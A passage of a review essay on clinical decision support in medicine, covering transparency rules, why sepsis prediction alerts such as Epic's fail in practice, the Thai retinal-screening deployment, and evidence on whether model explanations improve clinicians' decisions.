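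| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Instructions for use that cover accuracy, limits, known risks, performance for particular patient groups, input requirements and any technical means of explaining outputs | Law since 2024, but these duties reach AI in medical devices in August 2027 at the earliest |

The FDA list is one way to meet the fourth criterion, on independent review, and developers may choose another. However, FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion whatever it displays, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Such software counts as a medical device. The Zurich doctors, who had minutes to judge a score, would probably not have time for that review. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper inviting comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, but the paper imposes no duties.

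ONC's reversal exposed a disagreement about who the list of attributes is for. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened it during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the people who actually read the list were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. These teams have different requirements from clinicians, so they may need the list even if clinicians rarely open it.

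The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, also entitles European patients to meaningful information about the logic and consequences of automated decisions about them. However, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute how much this requires.

A CDSS can satisfy these rules without giving clinicians what they want. The senior doctor in Zurich asked for a record of what the team did on the day of a high score and what happened to the patient afterwards. None of the lists includes this, though the FDA item on individual patients comes closest. Clinicians may also want stronger evidence than the law demands. Hekler and Buettner report that over 90% of nearly 1,200 American physicians wanted information such as proof of efficacy and validation data. Of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, 22 had gone through a randomised trial.

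### Who does the work and who gains

Earlier conversations could have prevented mistakes like the Zurich heatmap. Other disagreements persist even when the parties understand each other, because they would bear different burdens.

One disagreement in the American fieldwork was over the labour of adapting decision support, although each side knew what the others needed. A vendor could sell the same content many times, but each hospital had to pay its own staff to adapt it. A hospital analyst said that a rule borrowed from another site might take six months to rebuild. People in all three groups told Ash and colleagues that sharing would be ideal, but some hospitals wanted payment for their work or feared legal liability. Another analyst said that a vendor did not want customers to pass on rules its consultants had written, because it hoped to sell them again.

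Removing the 31 attributes moves work in the same direction. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule that removes them, presents the cuts as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give them more time for their customers' needs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed the rule in general terms but was still studying the details. A hospital that wants the same information will now have to require it in the purchase contract and check the tool's performance itself. A large hospital group can probably insist on such a contract term, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to do the checking.

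Within a hospital, too, the person who enters the data may not be the one who benefits. If the Zurich developers had added the field for bedside findings, someone, perhaps a nurse, would have had to fill it in after each examination so that a doctor could read a better score. People asked to do such work may leave it to others, as specialists did with the shared problem list in the hospital that Zhou and colleagues studied. Money can divide the parties in the same way. A clinician in a German study of AI for diabetic eye disease complained that the practice would make no profit while "the large corporation somehow gets 50 euros per photo".

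Patients and managers conflict over human control of AI. Patients want a clinician to check the AI's result. Clinicians also have a reason to check it, since both types of vendor in the American fieldwork held that clinicians are responsible for the decision. But managers often buy diagnostic AI to save time. In a hypothetical case where a radiologist needs five minutes to read a scan and four to check the AI's reading, the hospital saves one minute per scan, and that saving must cover the price of the software. Telling the radiologist to check faster would save more time but give the patient less of the human judgement that the hospital promised. One doctor quoted by Kuo and colleagues thought that having to double-check everything would make the AI useless. Others expected the AI to take the easy cases and leave them with a day of difficult ones, which a manager would count as a gain in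 efficiency.

Patients' requirements can also conflict with each other. They ask for systems trained on every kind of patient, but some also want hospitals to collect as little data as possible. Each person who withholds a record gains some privacy, while the resulting harm falls mostly on later patients who resemble them. An interviewer can record both wishes accurately, but a hospital or legislature still has to decide how much of each to grant.

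## How can a system that meets its specification fail in practice?

A CDSS may do little for patients even when stakeholders agree on what they want and developers build it. A specification usually states how accurate the model must be, but a correct output is not enough to improve care. Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), in *Decision tools in health care*, discussed a review of controlled trials in which about a third of the systems had failed to change what clinicians did, although all were mature enough to go on trial. They suggested that the output may have come too late or convinced nobody, or that users may have been unable to follow the advice, for instance because the drug cost too much. Some clinicians may also have been doing as well as circumstances allowed already. Liu and colleagues advised developers to start with the steps that lead to the action they want from a clinician, rather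 than with the software's accuracy.

The invented sepsis alert shows how quickly the benefit can shrink, even when a system performs exactly as the hospital asked. This time, the hospital asked for a sensitivity of 80% (the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags) and a specificity of 85% (the share of other patients whom it does not flag), and the alert achieves both. In 1,000 admissions, 60 of them with sepsis, it flags 48 patients with sepsis and 141 of the 940 without it. About a quarter of its 189 alerts are therefore correct.

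### Advice that comes too late

If half of the 48 correct alerts come after treatment has begun, only 24 of the 189 alerts provide useful information. Sensitivity is still 80%, because the usual calculation doesn't account for what the doctor already knew.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model flagged 6,971 of them but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis cases it caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

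Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, they measured the model's performance three times, excluding more of the later scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
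| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives falling percentages for this model as shares of cases identified, but they appear to be AUCs from this study. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

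Kamran and colleagues also calculated the AUC with only antibiotics and fluids as signs of treatment, and at 0.55 it was hardly better. This version excludes lactate tests, which a doctor may order before deciding to treat, when an alert might still help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and its timing is much improved. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that recognition, depending on the health system.

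Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger drop on one measure in a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. In a silent trial, the model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the scores. Excluding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUC of 0.89, but excluding those from after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. The new version therefore seems to add information before treatment starts, but less before clinicians first suspect sepsis.

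### Advice that comes too early

An alert can also reach doctors before they can check it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learned sepsis alert, at a 285-bed community hospital. After early feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the developers made the alert wait until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

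The interviews suggest why clinicians wanted this. Like the clinicians in Zurich, they relied on what they could see at the bedside, and under treatment guidelines they are supposed to act on specific symptoms. When an alert flags a patient who looks well, the doctor cannot confirm it or rule it out, and may well dismiss it. Some also worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care, forcing doctors to treat patients they did not believe were ill.

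Delaying an alert shortens the warning time but may make clinicians more likely to respond. Across five hospitals, clinicians entered evaluations for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably contributed to clinicians' trust. However, they did not compare the delayed alert with one that fired earlier, and clinicians also attributed their trust to respected colleagues' advice, their own experience with the system and the chance to question its developers.

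The right moment for an alert can also change. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or seeing for themselves that patients whose alerts they had dismissed turned out to have sepsis. A hospital with such evidence could perhaps switch on the earlier alerts without changing the model.

### More alerts than staff can answer

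In the invented hospital, 24 of the 189 alerts were both correct and early enough. If staff have time for only 100 and choose them at random, they answer about 13 useful alerts (100 × 24/189). So at most 13 of the 60 patients get timely help from an alert that detects 80% of sepsis cases. Staff might do better than chance if they started with the highest scores, but might not if they answered whichever alerts appeared during a quiet hour.

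This calculation favors the model by assuming only one alert per patient. Epic's model computes a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient can cross the threshold repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the difference this makes in a silent trial of the model's second version at three hospitals in and around Boston.

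The researchers first counted each of 31,951 hospitalisations once, which gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what a doctor on the ward would experience, but it is somewhat harsh because an alert ten hours before sepsis begins counts as false. Wong and colleagues, who allowed 12 hours, found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

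Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a while, but this may make the system less accurate. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the total number fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same thing, the AUC dropped to 0.53, almost chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and the silence then hides the alert that would have come at the right time. They tested a version that had not been retrained on local patients, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a hospital that plans to silence alerts can't assume that the accuracy it measured without silencing will hold.

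Staff who get too many alerts may start to dismiss them without much thought, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this to both workload and the model's errors, and the low response rate alone is not enough to separate their effects.

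### Missing and poor input data

A model that is accurate on good data may receive worse data in the clinic. A well-known example comes from Thailand, where Google tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups and e-mailed the pictures to a specialist, who typically replied within one to two weeks. Google's system could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

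For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses over eight months at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The developers had designed it to reject images below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

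Rejecting blurred pictures is a sensible way to avoid wrong answers, but an accuracy figure that covers only the accepted pictures leaves out the effects of rejection on patients and nurses. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose picture was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which might mean losing a day's work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing pictures, and they were especially frustrated when the system rejected a picture in which they could see no disease.

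The system also had to upload each picture, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had waited since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". A model's specification would not normally cover the clinic's internet connection.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study in Thailand's national screening programme, compared the model with retina specialists who read the same patients' images, and the model itself did well. When it reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 75.6% for the specialists. When it reported no disease, it was right 95.5% of the time, against 92.4% for the specialists.

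Some of the problems were also easy to fix. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team changed the rules so that eye specialists first reviewed rejected pictures together with the patient's records, which avoided some unnecessary trips. Other nurses benefited from the system. One had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool. The Thai study therefore shows that the system's accuracy was a poor guide to how a day at the clinic would go, not that the system was useless.

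Poor pictures are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge, a medical news service, reported on an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a photographer trained in eye photography, while medical assistants took the photographs in primary care.

With sepsis models, the problem is more often that a result does not exist yet. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the second version of its model during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count, a common laboratory test, is available. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The model's published AUC doesn't cover them,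 and a hospital with a slow laboratory will have more of them.

Conditions are harder still in an ambulance. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical technicians and paramedics about their work and AI tools they might use. Nineteen described information becoming distorted as it passed from caller to dispatcher to crew. One said the New York dispatch system lists any injury as "injury major", whether it is a toe injury or an amputation. The same person had several times been dispatched for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. In such cases, a CDSS that worked from the dispatch note would start with the wrong problem, however good its model was.

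Seven of the 25 participants worried about lost connections and system failures, particularly in rural areas. One predicted that if a tool lost its connection in the field, nobody would take it out again. These are expectations, and Hou and colleagues did not observe a decision support system in use. The crews did, however, have first-hand experience of bad dispatch information.

### A label that is not the decision

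A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. For many sepsis models, the label is when a patient will meet Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines a suspected infection with failing organs. But the doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics now. A computer can't look up in the record whether a doctor suspected an infection, so researchers infer it from orders for cultures and antibiotics.

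The label therefore depends partly on what doctors did. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out patients with sepsis who were never treated for it. If the model had flagged such a patient, the evaluation would have recorded a false alert, even though hospitals buy the system to find these patients.

The label can also come too late for the decision. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that met its specification by predicting Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would still be three hours later than the average clinician's choice. Eight written cases are a small sample,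 and it is easier to be decisive on paper than on a ward, but the difference would matter unless the average were wrong by several hours.

Disagreement over how to label sepsis also explains part of the dispute about the first version of Epic's model. The 2021 validation found an AUC of 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model could therefore meet Epic's specification but not the hospital's, even if both had calculated its accuracy correctly.

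Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of sepsis definition matters by applying three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and the same model scores. They had trained the model on Sepsis-3, which gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The definition used for American hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the one used for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A buyer who sees only "AUC 0.94" doesn't know which patients the model is good at finding. None of the three definitions identifies the patients who would benefit from antibiotics now.

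### Different patients

If the hypothetical alert is used in a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it produces 16 true alerts and 147 false ones. About one alert in ten is correct, compared with one in four before, although the software has not changed.

Real figures can be close to this. Sepsis-3 cases made up 2.9% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham. Dutta and colleagues found that, with a threshold that caught 82% of these cases, staff would have to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

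Sensitivity and specificity also change in practice. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 37 in Emory's hospitals in Atlanta but at 14 in Michigan. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught less than 60% of its cases. The model also performed worse at the two health systems that contributed only large referral centres, which treat more complicated patients. More of their patients seem to develop sepsis during their stay, which is harder to predict than sepsis that begins at home. These differences remained even though all four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients.

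Averages can hide the same problem within a single organisation. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most encounters in the study were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. These patients are mostly easy to distinguish from those with sepsis, so they raise the overall AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC over the whole encounter was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall, so a ward manager who bought the system because of the overall figure would get worse performance than expected.

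### Nobody in a position to act

Even a correct and timely output is wasted if the person who receives it can't act on it. In the Thai clinics, for example, the original rules did not let nurses overrule a rejection, even when they were confident that the eye was healthy. Before the system arrived, several nurses had complained that doctors dismissed their readings, and they hoped that its results would back them up.

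In an ambulance, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of free hands. Hou and colleagues found that almost all the devices crews use have to be looked at and operated by hand. One partner usually examines and treats the patient while the other talks to the family, and if a suggestion arrives while both are busy, nobody reads it. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees feared that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention, and four thought that using it would take too long, especially if they had to check its answers elsewhere.

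Some hospitals give the alert to someone with the time and means to respond. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes Sepsis Watch, which sends its output to nurses on the hospital's rapid-response team. The nurses assess the risk and contact the emergency doctor. This spares the doctor many false alerts, but the hospital has to pay for the nurses' time.

The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes a randomised trial of a similar arrangement in 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For one group, the system showed a warning in the record and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1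 days against 22.5). The control group had neither the warning nor the notification, so the trial cannot show how much the pharmacist contributed.

Epic made a related argument in defence of its model after the study by Kamran and colleagues appeared. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and reported better outcomes for patients. A more recent study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, gives this some support. It covers one health system before and after clinicians could see the model's scores. Afterwards, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% the researchers expected without visible scores, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected. A one-third fall in deaths would be remarkable for an alert, but the study was not randomised, and the period with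 visible scores lasted only four months. Sepsis was also less common during those months, so part of the improvement may have come from healthier patients.

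## Do explanations of the model's output narrow the gap?

Explanations are meant to help a clinician who sees "20%" on a screen and has little basis for deciding whether to believe it. They do nothing for a sepsis alert that arrives after treatment has begun. Even so, they are the remedy that researchers have studied most, and many regard the lack of them as a main obstacle to adoption.

The argument for explanations is that they help clinicians use information the model lacks. Suppose again that a nurse knows a patient's fast pulse comes from climbing the stairs. If an explanation attributes most of a high sepsis score to the pulse, the nurse has a reason to discount the score that the number alone would not give. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe this as a plausibility check, in which clinicians compare the model's reasons with their own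 knowledge and decide when to override it. Such checks might also expose a model that predicts well for bad reasons. One concern in the interview study *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* was that a model might rely on statistical accidents in its data that are unrelated to the disease.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* argues that doctors and patients need to know the relevant factors in a decision to choose freely, give informed consent and settle who is accountable. Without this knowledge, the system may become a "third authority" that both find hard to ignore.

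If explanations help clinicians check a model's advice, clinicians who have them should accept more of its good advice and reject more of its bad advice. Greater confidence would not be enough to show this, because people can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

### The 2025 survey

Gambetti and colleagues searched three databases and kept papers published after 2017 in highly ranked conferences or top-quartile journals. Each paper also had to make clear which explanation method it used and how people had evaluated it. This left 31 studies, ten in critical care and seven in radiology.

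Twelve of the studies used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. A few used LIME, which makes small changes to a patient's data, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. For images, several used Grad-CAM or a related method, which colours the regions of a scan that contributed most to the output. Sixteen studies relied on surveys, and the others used interviews, focus groups, think-aloud sessions or a mixture. The studies had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had at least 30. Gambetti and colleagues rated participants' perception of the system as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

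They grouped the findings into four themes. The largest is improvement in risk assessment, which covers most of the positive studies. The second is clinicians' preference for established practice. In a study of a tool that predicts dangerous heart rhythms, for example, explanations increased clinicians' confidence but didn't change their decisions. The third is that reactions differ by role and seniority. Less experienced clinicians found one X-ray system with explanations mentally demanding, while in another study senior clinicians had more trouble. The last is friction between stakeholders during development, which includes only the Zurich study.

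The twenty positive results and zero negative ones are ratings of what clinicians thought of the systems, not measures of performance. The bar for a negative rating was also high, since clinicians had to see the explanations as a clear barrier to making decisions. Gambetti and colleagues list a melanoma study under improved risk assessment, although they report that its explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

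The survey's choice of venues may also have favoured positive results. If prestigious journals and conferences prefer clear, positive findings, a study in which clinicians were indifferent to the explanations was more likely to appear in a less prestigious journal, which the survey excluded, or to go unpublished. Nobody knows how large this effect is in the survey.

The survey's abstract also wrongly describes Grad-CAM as model-agnostic, stating that over 80% of the studies used "post-hoc, model-agnostic approaches such as SHAP and Grad-CAM". A post-hoc method explains a model after training, and a model-agnostic one needs only the model's inputs and outputs. SHAP is both, but the survey's own taxonomy classes Grad-CAM as model-specific because it depends on the internal workings of a particular kind of neural network. The survey's list of studies labels only 20 of the 31 (65%) as model-agnostic.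 The error doesn't affect the ratings of perception, but it could lead a hospital to expect that it can add Grad-CAM to a vendor's model without access to the model's internals.

### How explanations affect decisions

Kovalchuk, Kopanitsa and colleagues (2020), in *Three-stage intelligent support of clinical decision making*, asked 19 doctors in Saint Petersburg to assess predictions of type 2 diabetes for real, anonymised patients. Each case came with one of three displays, chosen at random. The first showed only a machine-learned estimate of the patient's five-year risk. The second added the result of FINDRISK, a standard risk questionnaire that Russian doctors already use. The third showed both, plus a SHAP chart. The doctors rated how far they agreed with the information, understood it and would use it.

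Gambetti and colleagues report that the doctors understood the display best when it showed the model's estimate with the questionnaire, less well when it also included a SHAP chart, and least when it showed the estimate alone. This suggests that a familiar measure makes a prediction easier to understand, and that adding a chart can undo part of the benefit. Gambetti and colleagues take the result as a sign that conventional practice may still outperform AI, but no doctor saw the questionnaire without the model, so the study can't compare the two. The questionnaire, FINDRISK, was also not a perfect match for the model because it estimates risk over ten years. The two figures for a patient could therefore differ without either being wrong.

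Diabetes predictions eventually turn out right or wrong, but advice about treatment is harder to judge because nobody can observe what a different treatment would have done for the same patient. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) built an interface for AI Clinician, an existing model that recommends treatment for sepsis. The model uses vital signs and laboratory results to assign a patient to one of 750 states. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) it estimates will do most to prevent death.

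Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while using the interface to make decisions about real patient cases. Explanations made them rate the model as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Some considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it as a whole, and others relied on at least part of every recommendation. The rest followed one part of a recommendation and adjusted or delayed another.

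Negotiation may be good clinical judgement, but it makes the model hard to evaluate. If the model recommends fluids and a vasopressor and the doctor gives only the fluids, the patient receives a combination that the model did not recommend. Estimates of how many lives the model could save assume that doctors follow its recommendations, so they don't apply to this patient.

In diagnosis, researchers can measure accuracy directly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested an explainable AI system with 116 clinicians. Compared with AI that gave no explanations, it increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but the gain in accuracy was not significant.

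A later eye-tracking study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI predictions alone. If there were equal numbers of melanomas and moles, that is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The dermatologists also fixed their eyes on the images more often, a sign of mental effort, when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex. Explanations that refer to the features dermatologists look for can improve accuracy a little, at least when there is time to study a picture.

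In a randomised experiment by Gombolay and colleagues (2024), which the survey includes as neutral, 81 members of two American neurology societies and 284 members of the general public received advice from a decision support system. Depending on the group, the advice came with a decision tree, a probability, one of several other kinds of explanation, or no explanation. The kind of explanation did not predict how well people performed, but those who found the system more explainable performed worse.

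This is a correlation, since researchers can't assign how clear people find an explanation. People who examine advice less closely may both find it clearer and miss more of its mistakes. Even so, the result is a reason not to substitute clarity ratings for measurements of decisions. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* describes similar disagreement across other fields, where some experiments report better decisions with explanations and others report negligible or harmful effects.

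### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Much of the newer research is about which kind of explanation clinicians prefer. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians in Pavia predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. Because SHAP was simple, the clinicians preferred it to a decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the variables depend on each other). But no pair of clinicians who rated the same explanations reached even moderate agreement about how understandable or useful they were. A single type of explanation will therefore probably suit only some of a hospital's staff.

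SHAP also did well in the study by Haas and colleagues. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. All 15 saw the same patient's risk explained in three ways:

| Explanation | What it showed | Average rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much each of seven blood values raised or lowered the risk | 1.26 |
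| Counterfactuals | Small changes in the blood values that would change the prediction | 2.20 |
| Anchors | A rule giving the conditions that were enough for the prediction | 2.53 |

Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the coloured bars, which gave them a quick overview, although seven were at first unsure about some part of the chart, such as what a SHAP value was. They also asked for information the chart lacked, including normal ranges and trends over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient at once. Haas and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and proposed showing a quick overview first, then more detail for those who want it.

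In Zurich, by contrast, a senior doctor did not find a heatmap of Shapley values useful. The German chart was simpler, with seven familiar blood values, and the interviewers explained how to read it. It also matched the cardiologists' expectations, because the value that mattered most was a hormone they already use to monitor heart failure. Two experienced cardiologists had checked beforehand that the explanations were clinically plausible. The interviews were therefore not a test of whether SHAP would help a doctor notice an implausible prediction.

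Adding a clinical interpretation may help more than changing the chart. In an experiment by Hur and colleagues (2025), described by Gambetti and colleagues, 63 clinicians saw predictions of how much blood a surgical patient would need. Trust, satisfaction and acceptance were higher when the SHAP chart came with a clinical explanation than with the chart alone or the prediction alone, though these are all measures of attitude.

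*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 studies of what health professionals want from AI. The professionals mostly wanted to know why the system had produced a result for a particular patient, and cared less about how the model worked in general. But they also wanted a system that fitted their workflow, worked with the EHR and was easy to use, and the review identifies these as primary conditions for adoption. Seventeen of the studies were purely qualitative, so the review can't show how much each factor changes actual use.

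In one of the 22 papers, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that rural clinics in China often could not follow a system's recommendations because they lacked the necessary equipment or drugs. No explanation can solve this problem, because a doctor there might understand exactly why the system recommended a test and still be unable to order it.

Explanations may also matter less over time. In a qualitative study of clinical decision support, Rahman (2026) found that explanations were critical for establishing trust in a new tool but became less important as users grew familiar with it and learned from experience how useful it was. This fits the Zurich doctor's request to see what had happened to the patient after an earlier high score. A hospital could meet that request by recording outcomes, without explaining the model.

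### Persuasive explanations of wrong advice

An explanation that sounds reasonable can increase trust in wrong advice. Bergomi and colleagues call this the "white box paradox", and it may have occurred in their study. Ten clinicians each judged ten predictions, five of them wrong, and agreed with 86% on average. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

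This figure warrants caution. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, but the hospital may not always have made the best decision. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have led them to trust the later ones. Most importantly, nobody judged the predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show that the explanations caused the agreement.

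An experiment that Haas and colleagues cite did make this comparison. Radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer, but they overruled its mistakes less often. These findings are compatible. Suppose that an explanation makes doctors more willing to follow advice by the same amount *d*, whether the advice is right or wrong, and that the model is right in a share *a* of cases. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the doctors' accuracy changes by:

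a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

If a model is right 80% of the time and an explanation raises the share of its advice that doctors follow by ten percentage points, their accuracy rises by six points. It rises because the doctors follow a usually correct model more often, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

The same explanation could do harm if most of a system's advice is wrong. In the invented hospital, only about a quarter of the sepsis alerts were correct. If doctors acted on ten more of every 100 alerts, whether or not they were correct, they would respond to 2.5 more patients with sepsis and 7.5 more without it. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of one more correct response outweighs the harm of three unnecessary ones. Merely persuasive explanations are therefore especially dangerous for alerts about rare conditions, where false alarms are common.

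Expertise seems to offer some protection. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions with help from AI. When the AI was wrong, the laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% if they read a language model's explanation along with the answer, and by 14.6% if they saw only the answer. The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with the explanations, their confidence corresponded better to whether they were right.

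This last result is some of the best support for the idea that explanations can serve as a check, since a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order a test. Gambetti and colleagues describe further support from a study by Ellenrieder and colleagues (2023) of what radiologists learned from AI systems. The radiologists learned false lessons from a poor system, but less so when its outputs came with explanations.

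Even experts can miss a bias, though. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. When they received biased AI advice with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias, but the fall doesn't mean that the explanations made matters worse.

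### Whether to abandon explanations

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. They do not object to models simple enough for experts to understand directly, and they accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults.

Their central argument is that a complete explanation of what a large neural network does is too complicated for a doctor to follow. An explanation simple enough to follow has to leave things out, so it may misrepresent the model, and the doctor can't tell when. They add that simplified explanations tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where a doctor would most want help.

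Even an accurate explanation of the model can mislead a doctor about the patient. A model may use an input unrelated to the disease because it helps correct for noise in another input. A chart of the most important inputs will include it, and a doctor may reasonably but wrongly take it for a warning sign.

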